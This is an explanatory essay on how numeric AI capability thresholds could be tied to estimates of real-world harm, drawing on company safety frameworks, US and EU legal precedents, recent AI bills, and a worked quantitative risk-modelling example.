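# Grounding numeric AI capability thresholds in estimates of real-world harm

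## What does it mean to tie an AI capability threshold to harm?

An AI capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model at which extra duties or safeguards apply to whoever builds or releases it. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models set such thresholds in their safety policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that 16 companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to state the points at which severe risks from a model would become intolerable without mitigation. Some now want such limits in law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to stop companies training or deploying ever more capable systems unless they meet matching safety standards, according to *Anthropic CEO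 calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (Gupta, 30 November 2026). Enforcing such a law would require a criterion that inspectors can check, and the obvious candidate is a test score.

Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60 percent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, because a model with that skill might help somebody make a biological weapon. A company whose model scores 63 percent will ask why the threshold is 60 and not 70. The regulator could reply that human specialists score about 60 on the same test, or that her advisers begin to worry at around that level. Both reasons may be sensible, but neither is based on an estimate of harm. To tie the threshold to harm, she would have to argue that attackers helped by models scoring below 60 succeed so rarely that expected deaths per year stay under a limit the public accepts,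 and that with help from models scoring above 60, expected deaths exceed that limit. Almost every part of that argument needs evidence.

The threshold in this case is the ability to help somebody make a weapon, while the cutoff is the 60 percent figure that the regulator takes as a sign that a model has that ability. Two experts can agree on the threshold and still set cutoffs 20 points apart.

### Four kinds of threshold

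Regulators and companies have stated thresholds in four main ways, which differ in how far the thing they measure is from harm. The most distant measure is computing power. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and that US Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold at 10^26. Compute thresholds are convenient because a developer can work out the figure before training starts. But better algorithms can give a smaller model dangerous abilities, and a very large model may be harmless. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI would therefore use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

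Capability thresholds describe what a model can do. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry covers a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, meaning help beyond what they would have had anyway. That wording comes from *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a comparison by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large American developers. The comparison found that capability thresholds had become the most common type of threshold for biological risk.

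An outcome-based threshold starts from a bad outcome and a scenario in which somebody uses the model to cause it. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats this as a possible compromise between the other types. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks applies to a model that gives enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale", where uplift means how much better people do with the AI system than with some stated alternative. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared this wording with OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks, a capability threshold based on what the model can automate, and concluded that the same model could meet OpenAI's level without yet meeting DeepMind's.

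A risk threshold directly limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found no AI company with such a limit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 defines severe harm to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, much as recent state laws do, but it gives no number for likelihood, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

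In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's logarithmic version of the measure and GPT-4 about 0.91, and strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. Perplexity is a property of the finished model, so it is probably closer to ability than a count of training operations is, but it is still far from a measure of harm. Pachocki conceded that it had not been clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists among his caveats that perplexity does not directly correspond to any task people care about. He named no first limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity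 Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If he had named 0.7, he could not have said what danger begins there. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes a fuller plan to use perplexity alongside other tests and to make progress past the first threshold depend on how well people can monitor the models.

### Principle against measurement

The closer a threshold is to harm, the harder it is to check. Koessler and colleagues centre their argument on this trade-off. They regard risk thresholds as the more principled kind because a limit on deaths or financial losses concerns what the public cares about. Such a limit also uses the same unit for a cyberattack as for an epidemic, whereas two capability thresholds that a company drew up separately may allow very different amounts of danger without anybody noticing. A company that has written down its limit in advance will also find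 it harder to decide that the risk is fine once it has a finished and expensive model.

Tying a threshold to harm requires a decent estimate of the risk, and nobody has one for frontier AI. There have been few incidents, and the worst possibilities are rare events for which there is little historical evidence. The relevant knowledge is also divided, since companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them and how well society could cope. Uncertain estimates are also easy to skew, and a company that may proceed only if the risk is below one in a million has a strong incentive to find that it is. Testing a capability is much simpler, because the developer can give the model a few hundred tasks and count how many it completes.

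Koessler and colleagues recommend using both a risk limit and a capability threshold. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which describes the pathways from a capability to a harm and attaches estimates to them, and finds the capability level at which the estimated risk passes the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which guides everyday decisions. Koessler and colleagues add that until estimates improve, the risk limit should inform the capability threshold but not dictate it. They warn that companies that skip the estimate tend to ask only whether a capability could lead to a disaster, not how likely that is. The resulting threshold can be too strict, because would-be attackers may lack access to the model or defences may have improved.

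### The chain from score to harm

For the 60 percent cutoff, following this advice means connecting a test score to a yearly quantity of harm. The usual quantity is expected harm, which Anterola and colleagues define for each type of attack as a product:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They calculate this for a world without the AI system and a world with it, then add up the differences across all types of attack. The score does not appear in the formula. They call it a key risk indicator, meaning a measurable stand-in that must give the regulator some information about one of the factors.

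| Link | What the regulator needs to know | What can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | How well the model does tasks that resemble the dangerous ones | The test itself, with an expert baseline (human experts' score on the same test) to give it scale |
| Real ability of a user | How much more a person achieves with the model than without it | Uplift trials, which compare a group given the AI with a control group |
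| Chance of success | Whether a more able attacker gets through every remaining step | Past cases; expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting and combining experts' probability estimates |
| Number of attempts | How many people try, and how many of them can use the model | Incident data, intelligence, the conditions of release |
| Harm per success | Deaths or losses from one successful attack | Incident data where there is any, otherwise models and elicitation |
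| Acceptable limit | How much expected harm is too much | A public decision, perhaps by comparison with other industries |

In practice, modellers mix these sources. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure that starts from historical frequencies and incident reports, then has at least one specialist in the field review every scenario and help revise the numbers.

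The early links look the firmest, but each has a gap. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues consider the best public measure to be a simulated corporate network that a model must work through in 32 steps, but they do not treat success there as a direct estimate of success in real crime. The gap between knowing and doing is wider in biology. The Frontier Model Forum notes that information alone may not give anyone access to a laboratory or dangerous materials. The number of attempts depends heavily on whether a developer offers a model only to vetted customers or lets anyone download its weights (the numerical parameters that make it work). Anterola and colleagues rate their evidence on how much release conditions matter as their weakest. Because the factors are multiplied together, a tenfold error in any of them produces a tenfold error in the result.

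The limit at the end of the chain is a different sort of problem, since no experiment can determine it. Precedents from other industries vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the tolerated likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and the country. Those two limits would give the regulator very different cutoffs even if she knew everything else perfectly.

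The hazards and time period a limit covers also matter. American space regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Either version is defensible, but testing a single hazard against the combined limit would be far too lenient. A limit on harm within 12 months would leave out harm from a weapons project that takes several years.

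### Better than what?

The size of a model's uplift depends on the baseline it is compared with. If a novice completes two of ten laboratory steps with internet search, four with last year's free chatbot and five with the new model, the new model's uplift is three steps over internet search and one step over the chatbot.

Developers compare their models against different baselines. OpenAI's biological threshold refers to the tools available in 2021. In the wording that the Frontier Model Forum collected in May 2025, Anthropic compared full access to the model with the online resources of 2023, for people with a basic science background, funding and up to a year to spend. Amazon used whatever research and tools are publicly available. The baseline for DeepMind's misuse thresholds is a world without generative AI, according to a footnote quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*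 (2025).

The advantage of comparing against a fixed year is that the baseline stays constant. If the baseline moves forward with the state of the art, each new model may seem to add little even as the total help available to an attacker grows. The Frontier Model Forum accepts this but worries that a fixed year will become too rigid as the world changes, and it leaves open which baseline to use.

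Comparing a model with its rivals shows what its release adds, but it can allow total risk to build up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that if each release is allowed to be a little worse than the last, total risk can grow exponentially. This is especially dangerous with downloadable weights, which nobody can recall. Koessler and colleagues raise a similar concern about companies including competitors' expected models in the baseline, since each firm could then justify behaving recklessly on the ground that the others will. For a regulator concerned with total harm, comparison with rivals therefore seems insufficient on its own.

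The increase in harm has to be measured in absolute terms, whatever the baseline. As Koessler and colleagues observe, a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks. The baseline also has to stay the same along the whole chain. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses as its baseline a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI. An uplift trial whose control group had last year's chatbot would not fit into that model, because it would leave out the old chatbot's contribution.

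### Ruling in and ruling out

The regulator's single line at 60 percent is also weak because it combines two cutoffs. She should treat the threshold as not reached below a rule-out cutoff and as reached above a rule-in cutoff, and there is no reason for the two to be the same number. A model that gets 20 percent on laboratory troubleshooting probably cannot coach a novice through an experiment. A model that gets 90 percent might, or the novice might still fail for lack of hands-on practice. OpenAI makes the same distinction in its framework, where some tests can help rule a threshold out, but passing them does not show that a model has reached it.

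The formula for expected harm helps to explain the asymmetry. If attackers need the tested skill and would have to get it from the model, a very low score pushes the added chance of success, and so the added harm, towards zero, whatever the other factors are. After a high score, all the other factors still have to be established. Ruling out harm is therefore much easier than establishing it, and a sensible regulator might replace her single threshold of 60 with two, at 40 and 80, and require evidence that is harder to get, such as an uplift trial, for scores in between. The gap between the two thresholds depends on whether she is more worried about releasing a dangerous model or burdening a harmless one.

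A low score, however, can understate a model's ability, because the testers may not have drawn out everything it can do. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on ability. Once a test is saturated, meaning that every new model scores near the top, it can no longer rule anything out. The Frontier Model Forum advises judging from several kinds of evidence, since a single test is unlikely to be conclusive.

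When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it says it errs on the side of caution and sometimes treats the model as having crossed it. In 2026, OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. After further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model does reach that level, because with the right tools Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The wording of that level may change. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the whole framework.

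## What does the law ask of a numeric limit?

The company whose model scored 63 percent could take the regulator to court. In the United States, the regulator's chances would depend mostly on whether a legislature or an agency chose the number. A legislature can set a limit almost anywhere, but an agency has to explain its choice, though not always with an estimate of harm.

Judges rarely question where a statute draws a line. Unless they have a special reason to look harder, they expect "little more than a plausible connection between legislative means and ends" (Ponomarenko 2018, *Virginia Law Review*). In 1955, for example, the Supreme Court upheld a state law that barred opticians from replacing broken glasses without a new prescription. If Congress wrote "60 percent on this test" into a statute, its lawyers could defend the number by pointing out that biologists worry about models that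 troubleshoot experiments as well as specialists do. That would probably be enough, without any estimate of deaths.

### Explaining a choice

In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (Justice White, 1983), the Supreme Court rejected the US Department of Transportation's argument that courts should be about as lenient with agencies as they are with Congress. In 1977 the federal road-safety agency had ordered carmakers to fit new cars with either airbags or automatic seatbelts, estimating that such devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1981 carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and owners could easily detach most of these belts permanently. The agency withdrew the requirement, saying that it could not reliably predict even a 5-point rise in seatbelt use and that such a small benefit did not justify a cost of about $1 billion.

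White wrote that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It fails if, for example, it ignores an important part of the problem or offers an explanation that its own evidence contradicts. All nine justices found that the road-safety agency had failed, because it still believed that airbags worked and had never considered simply requiring them.

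The part of the case closest to the regulator's problem is the dispute over belts, on which the justices split five to four. Belt use averaged 84 percent in Volkswagen Rabbits with automatic belts and 34 percent in those with manual ones. The agency doubted that these figures would hold for all cars, since the Rabbits would not start with the belt undone and their buyers were not typical. An uplift trial raises a similar doubt, because its volunteers may differ from real attackers.

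The Court left it to the agency to decide whether the studies generalised, but objected that the agency had not considered how people who wore seatbelts some of the time would respond to automatic belts. Between 20 and 50 percent of motorists were in this group. Once a driver reattaches an automatic belt, it keeps working by itself, so forgetfulness favours its use. The four dissenters thought the agency's explanation was adequate, if "by no means a model".

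A regulator who sets a cutoff at 60 percent can therefore decide whether a trial with biology students is evidence about would-be attackers, and a court will be slow to overrule her, but she must address the question. She also cannot rely on uncertainty alone. White accepted that agencies often have to act on inconclusive data, but he held that an agency must explain the evidence it has and cannot merely recite the words "substantial uncertainty". The reasons must also be the agency's own. Courts do not accept justifications that its lawyers think of afterwards, so a risk model that she commissioned after the company sued would come too late.

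### Significant risk

A numeric limit can have a rational connection to the evidence without being tied to harm, depending on what Congress asked the agency to do. If Congress told an agency to identify models that match specialists at laboratory troubleshooting, the specialists' average score would directly justify a 60 percent limit. If Congress instead told it to keep the public safe, the agency would still have to make most of the argument for that limit.

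The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran into this difficulty with benzene, a chemical in motor fuels and solvents. Its founding statute requires its standards to be "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had not found that 10 ppm had ever caused a case. It applied a general policy for substances that cause cancer, which did not depend on evidence of a leukaemia risk at 10 ppm. Under that policy, it presumed that no level was safe and set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go.

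The Supreme Court struck the new limit down in 1980. Justice Stevens, writing the main opinion for four justices, reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, so before lowering the limit OSHA had to find that workers faced a significant risk at the existing one and that a change could reduce it. Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote against the limit because he thought Congress had given the agency too little guidance about how much safety to aim for. The other four justices dissented.

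Stevens also discussed how precise the finding had to be, in a passage that only two other justices joined. OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but this was "not a mathematical straitjacket", and the agency had no duty to calculate the exact probability of harm. If the odds were one in a billion that somebody would die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk could not be significant. If the odds were one in a thousand that regularly breathing petrol vapour would be fatal, a reasonable person might well call it significant. These odds differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left the agency to decide where between them a risk becomes significant. He also said that OSHA did not have to wait for deaths, and that it could make cautious assumptions and err towards overprotection as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supported those assumptions.

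This is a modest demand, and OSHA could perhaps have met it with an industry witness's estimate that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. At that rate, 15 workers would die over a 45-year working life, or one in 2,000, which is half the risk Stevens gave as an example of a significant one. But OSHA had rejected the estimate without saying whether two deaths every six years would be significant, and the Court would not make that finding for the agency.

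OSHA had also banned skin contact with benzene because it assumed that skin absorbs enough of it to be dangerous. A lower court faulted the agency for not checking, since an expert had testified, without contradiction, that a simple test would settle whether skin absorbs benzene. The Supreme Court rejected the ban because OSHA had not found a significant risk, and did not decide whether the agency should have run the test. If the lower court was right, an AI regulator who could have resolved a key uncertainty with a quick and cheap trial but did not run one would be in a weak position.

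Stevens also pointed out that an agency can keep testing its assumptions after it sets a limit. If OSHA set a limit of 5 ppm, it could still require employers to monitor and medically test workers whose exposure was lower, and tighten the limit if those workers fell ill. The AI equivalent would be to collect incident reports on models that score below the cutoff as well as above it.

The rule about significant risk came from the wording of one statute, so it would not automatically apply to an AI agency. Stevens noted that for some toxic substances Congress has put the burden of proof on whoever claims that the substance is safe. An AI law could do the same and require the developer to show that a model above 60 percent is safe enough to release. Gaps in the evidence would then count against the developer instead of the regulator. Because so little can be proved about these risks, the side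 with the burden would probably lose many of the close cases, so the choice of who carries it could matter more than where the cutoff is.

OSHA could still set limits after the benzene case. A year later, the Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust in a case about whether the agency also had to weigh costs against benefits.

### Where the benzene numbers came from

Chemical limits are a natural model for AI thresholds because they also set a legal cutoff on a continuous measurement. Benzene had several limits over 30 years, and the opinion gives the reasons for each.

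| Year | Who set the limit | Limit | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Massachusetts | 35 ppm | Strong evidence that high exposures cause serious blood disorders |
| 1969 | American National Standards Institute, a private standards body | 10 ppm | A national consensus standard |
| 1971 | OSHA | 10 ppm | Congress had told it to adopt existing consensus standards |
| 1978 | OSHA | 1 ppm | Leukaemia at higher exposures; the lowest level that industry could feasibly reach |

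The people who set these limits had evidence that AI regulators lack. They could measure exposure in the same unit in a Turkish shoe workshop and an Ohio factory, and they could count the sick. Turkish shoemakers who breathed between 150 and 650 ppm of benzene developed leukaemia at a rate of 13 per 100,000, when the expected rate was 6. At two Ohio plants, workers exposed in the 1940s had at least five times the expected rate. With enough such data, scientists can draw a dose-response curve, which shows how illness rises with exposure. Nobody can draw one for AI, because there are no victims of attackers helped by models that scored 50 percent to compare with victims of attackers helped by models that scored 70. Benzene also affected the body in the same way in 1978 as in 1948, whereas each new model behaves differently from the last and defences against attackers change.

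Even so, the numbers involved a lot of judgment. Most of the leukaemia cases came from exposures far above 10 ppm, so any estimate for 10 ppm depended on how the scientist extrapolated from higher exposures. The first report on the Ohio plants wrongly suggested that exposures there had generally been between zero and 15 ppm, and OSHA issued an emergency limit of 1 ppm partly because of it. Two expert bodies also had different limits. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists used 25 ppm, but OSHA adopted the other body's limit of 10 ppm because Congress had told it to choose the more protective standard where two conflicted.

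OSHA made the 10 ppm benzene limit federal law without finding a significant risk or going through its normal rulemaking procedure, because Congress had ordered it to adopt standards that industry and professional bodies had already agreed on. Its later 1 ppm limit failed because OSHA had not made that finding, even though it had held public hearings and compiled a long record. Congress could take the same shortcut with AI by directing an agency to adopt thresholds that the leading developers already share. This would produce enforceable limits quickly, but they would be only as well grounded as the companies had made them.

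### Precaution in Europe

European law gives regulators more room to act before the evidence is complete, but it still requires some scientific basis. In 1998 the Council of the European Union withdrew permission to use four antibiotics as growth promoters in animal feed. It feared that bacteria in livestock would develop resistance to drugs that doctors also need, and pass that resistance on to people. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, one of the four, challenged the ban. The Court of First Instance upheld it in 2002.

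According to *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002), the court held that authorities can act without conclusive evidence that a risk is real or of how serious it would be. But they may not act on "mere conjecture", and must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, normally from independent experts. If the data are too thin for a full assessment, they can act on the best that is available.

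The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, where the worry first arose, but that a full risk assessment was impossible without figures on how much resistance passes from livestock to people. The Council banned the drug anyway, and the court accepted this because the committee's role was only to advise. An authority that departs from such advice must give scientific reasons at least as good as those it rejects. Segnana approves of having scientists assess the risk and politicians decide how much of it society should accept.

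A European regulator could therefore probably defend the 60 percent cutoff without an estimate of expected deaths. She would need an expert assessment, supported by studies, of how a model above that level might help an attacker, and she could act even if some of her advisers preferred a 70 percent cutoff. An American agency working under a statute like OSHA's would also have to show that a significant risk was more likely than not.

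### What the AI laws contain

American lawmakers have so far left the choice of capability cutoffs mostly to developers. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, was the first US law on frontier AI. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both require developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks and to report safety incidents to state officials. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that lawmakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. California therefore trusted companies to design their own risk management, while requiring them to disclose the evidence for it and giving government bodies the power to check their claims. A company that chooses its own cutoff under such a law does not have to give a court the explanation that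 *State Farm* requires of an agency.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have required companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The governor's amendments then brought the act closer to California's law, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds that the two now have largely identical scope. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction required at the time, according to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). An auditor can establish whether a company did what it promised, but will find it harder to judge whether the company put its cutoff in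 the right place.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, suggests that this pattern is no accident. The most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that such laws go out of date. SB 53 tries to deal with this through an annual report from a state agency, but the group wants federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce formal standards. An agency that used this power to set a cutoff would have to explain it.

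Congress has not gone that far. In June 2026, two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that its provisions on frontier models closely tracked the three state laws. The draft would also have written the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law, but FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes the center's guidelines and standards as voluntary. Since nobody would have to follow them, a cutoff in one of these guidelines would be unlikely to be tested in court.

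The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The bill on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, appeared on 23 July. According to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, it would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. Trahan's office said the act would bring the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote of the full House on a combined package in December.

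Accounts of the FRONTIER Act differ on what would trigger its duties. Saxena reports that they would depend on what a system can do, which sounds like a capability threshold. But Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the lawmakers' own summary ties them to the size of the developer. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, praises the bill for setting a single standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", without writing any one testing method into law. The government would license competing verifiers, let them improve their methods, and revoke the licence of any whose work proved unsound. In practice the verifiers would probably have to decide what score counts as adequate. If the government revoked a licence because a verifier's cutoff was too lax, it would presumably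 have to explain what was wrong with the number, which would start the argument about harm.

Lawmakers have been more willing to put a number on the harm itself. The clearest example is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in autumn 2026. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government could block a model only if there were an imminent threat of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The clause resembles one in SB 53. Like OpenAI's definition of severe harm, it gives no probability, and its figures are for a single disaster, whereas expected harm is a yearly total.

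Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that an evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the department, which would take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, DC. The judge would decide whether to halt the model, and no other part of the government could do so. Reporters noted that the bar is high and that Anthropic would be subject to the law. An Anthropic spokesperson called the policies "sensible".

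None of these state laws or federal bills includes a test score, at least as their sponsors, supporters and analysts describe them. The EU AI Act sets a numeric threshold, but for computing power. Anthropic's draft bill would make the regulator's cutoff almost irrelevant for the company with the 63 percent model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that a disaster was imminent, and a score on a troubleshooting test could be only a small part of that case. OSHA had to show much less about benzene. Enforcing the "speed limits" that Anthropic's chief executive wants would require a definition of how capable is too capable, which the company's draft bill lacks.

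## How does a risk model turn a test score into expected harm?

A regulator defending her 60 percent cutoff as a limit on harm would need to calculate expected deaths or financial losses from a test score. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, proposes one method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed another, based on a statistical tool called a Bayesian network. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats these as the two leading proposals, though its main authors include people who worked on both.

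### Building the model

SaferAI's method has six steps. The first is to choose scenarios, because nobody can model every possible attack. The modellers list types of attacker, target and method of attack, then combine them, which gave 560 combinations for cyberattacks. They dropped unrealistic ones, such as amateur hackers attacking well-guarded defence targets, and kept a smaller set that mostly resembled past attacks and in which a language model might help. This favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent that spreads worms among self-driving cars. SaferAI thinks the bias may be justified in a forecast that covers only 12 months.

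In the second step, the modellers turn each scenario into a formula. It is the same product of attempts, chance of success and harm as before, except that SaferAI splits the number of attempts in two, since AI could both attract new attackers and let each of them attack more often:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The chance of success is usually the most complicated factor, so the modellers break the attack into stages. If every stage must succeed, they multiply the chances:

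P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance of completing a stage once the attacker has completed the ones before it. If several independent routes lead to the same goal and the attacker can try them all, the chance that at least one works is:

P = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₖ)

For example, suppose a criminal can get into a company's network by tricking an employee, which works with probability 0.3, or by exploiting a software flaw, which works with probability 0.2. The chance that both fail is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so a criminal who tries both gets in with probability 0.44. If trying one route would alert the company and close off the other, the criminal has to pick one, and the probability is at most 0.3.

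The modellers also have to decide how finely to divide an attack into stages. A short, specific stage is easier to estimate and to match with a test. But experts often know how frequently attackers get into networks without knowing how they do it, and a detailed model will miss some routes that an overall estimate would have covered. SaferAI therefore leaves a stage whole when there are data on how often attackers complete it but not on how they do so.

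The third step is to estimate every factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. To test whether its reviewers would notice bad numbers, SaferAI replaced three of the 12 probabilities in a ransomware scenario with false ones, each with a plausible rationale. The reviewer, a cybersecurity expert, objected to all three. For one stage, the modellers' best guess was 50 percent, the false figure was 85 percent, and he suggested 60 percent. This is mildly reassuring, but the test had only one reviewer, and he knew that some of the numbers might be false. The modellers had also rated their sources for all three original estimates as weak.

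Next, the modellers choose a key risk indicator for each factor. SaferAI uses benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) instead of uplift trials, because benchmarks are cheap to run and can be used on any model, while a trial result goes out of date with the next release. Models must not already score near the maximum on the benchmark, researchers must accept it as a sound measure, and its tasks must resemble the relevant stage of the attack. For now, each factor gets one benchmark, even if the stage requires several skills.

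The fifth step connects scores to harm. Experts estimate what a factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve a given benchmark task more than nine times in ten but mostly failed at anything harder. The modellers repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty to get a rough curve from benchmark performance to the factor, such as the chance of completing a stage. Doing this for one scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. To save effort, SaferAI skips factors that AI can hardly change, such as stages that attackers already complete more than 85 percent of the time.

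Finally, the modellers combine the experts' estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. For each factor, an expert has given a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. A computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible totals, which allows claims such as "there is a 90 percent chance that annual damage will exceed $1 billion". Each draw uses only one expert's estimates because somebody who thinks AI helps a lot with one stage probably thinks it helps with the others too. If a draw mixed experts, high and low estimates would partly cancel out, and the total would look more certain than it is.

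SaferAI has tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. It expects the method to work for biological weapons too, but modellers would have far fewer past attacks to learn from.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at a certain kind of extortion. They have to break into a company's network (a chance of 0.5), find files worth stealing (0.2), and get away with enough of them to make the company pay (0.1). Each success does $1 million of harm. Without AI, the expected harm is:

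1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × $1 million = $10 million per year

A new AI model makes it easier to find the files and changes nothing else. The regulator has decided that AI may add at most $15 million of harm a year, for a total of $25 million. The chance of finding the files can therefore rise from 0.2 to 0.5, because 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $1 million is $25 million. Experts look at a hacking test and judge that criminals would have a 0.5 chance of finding the files with the help of a model that scores 60 percent. The regulator can justify setting the cutoff at 60 percent rather than 70, because a model that scored 70 would probably push the harm past her limit.

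But the experts are not sure the figure is 0.5. Suppose they think it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 for a model that scores 60 percent.

| Chance of finding the files | Expected harm per year | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (no AI) | $10 million | none |
| 0.3 (lowest estimate) | $15 million | $5 million |
| 0.5 (best guess) | $25 million | $15 million |
| 0.8 (highest estimate) | $40 million | $30 million |

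A model exactly at the cutoff might add a third of the harm that the regulator allows, or twice the allowed amount. The same uncertainty makes it hard to say where the cutoff should be. Suppose the experts' highest estimates reach the limit of 0.5 at a score of 40, and their lowest estimates reach it only at 80. All the experts then expect a model scoring below 40 to stay within the limit and one scoring above 80 to exceed it, so the regulator could cite their estimates to justify a rule-out cutoff of 40 and a rule-in cutoff of 80.

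The example also makes the regulator's task too easy by assuming that AI affects only one stage. If a model raised the chance of completing each of the three stages by half, to 0.75, 0.3 and 0.15, it would add $23.75 million a year to expected harm. The same improvement in finding files alone would add only $5 million. Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that an AI model that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others. Yet most current risk models treat the factors as independent. Estimating the connections between factors takes a lot of work, since a risk model with five factors has 10 pairs and one with ten has 45.

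SaferAI acknowledges one such gap in its method, which does not account for the likelihood that more criminals will try an attack once it becomes easier. If attempts in the example rose to 1,500 a year, a chance of about 0.33 of finding the files would be enough to bring the total to $25 million. The cutoff would then have to be lower than 60, even though the experts' view of what a score of 60 means had not changed.

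The estimate of harm per success can also be too low if it misses rare, extreme attacks. Suppose one success in every 1,000 did $1 billion of harm. The average harm per success would roughly double to $2 million, which would also double the expected harm. But with ten successes a year, such an attack would happen about once a century, so the regulator's records would probably not include one. SaferAI says that its method is likely to underestimate the risk in cases like this, and would model extreme events separately.

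### The experts' estimates

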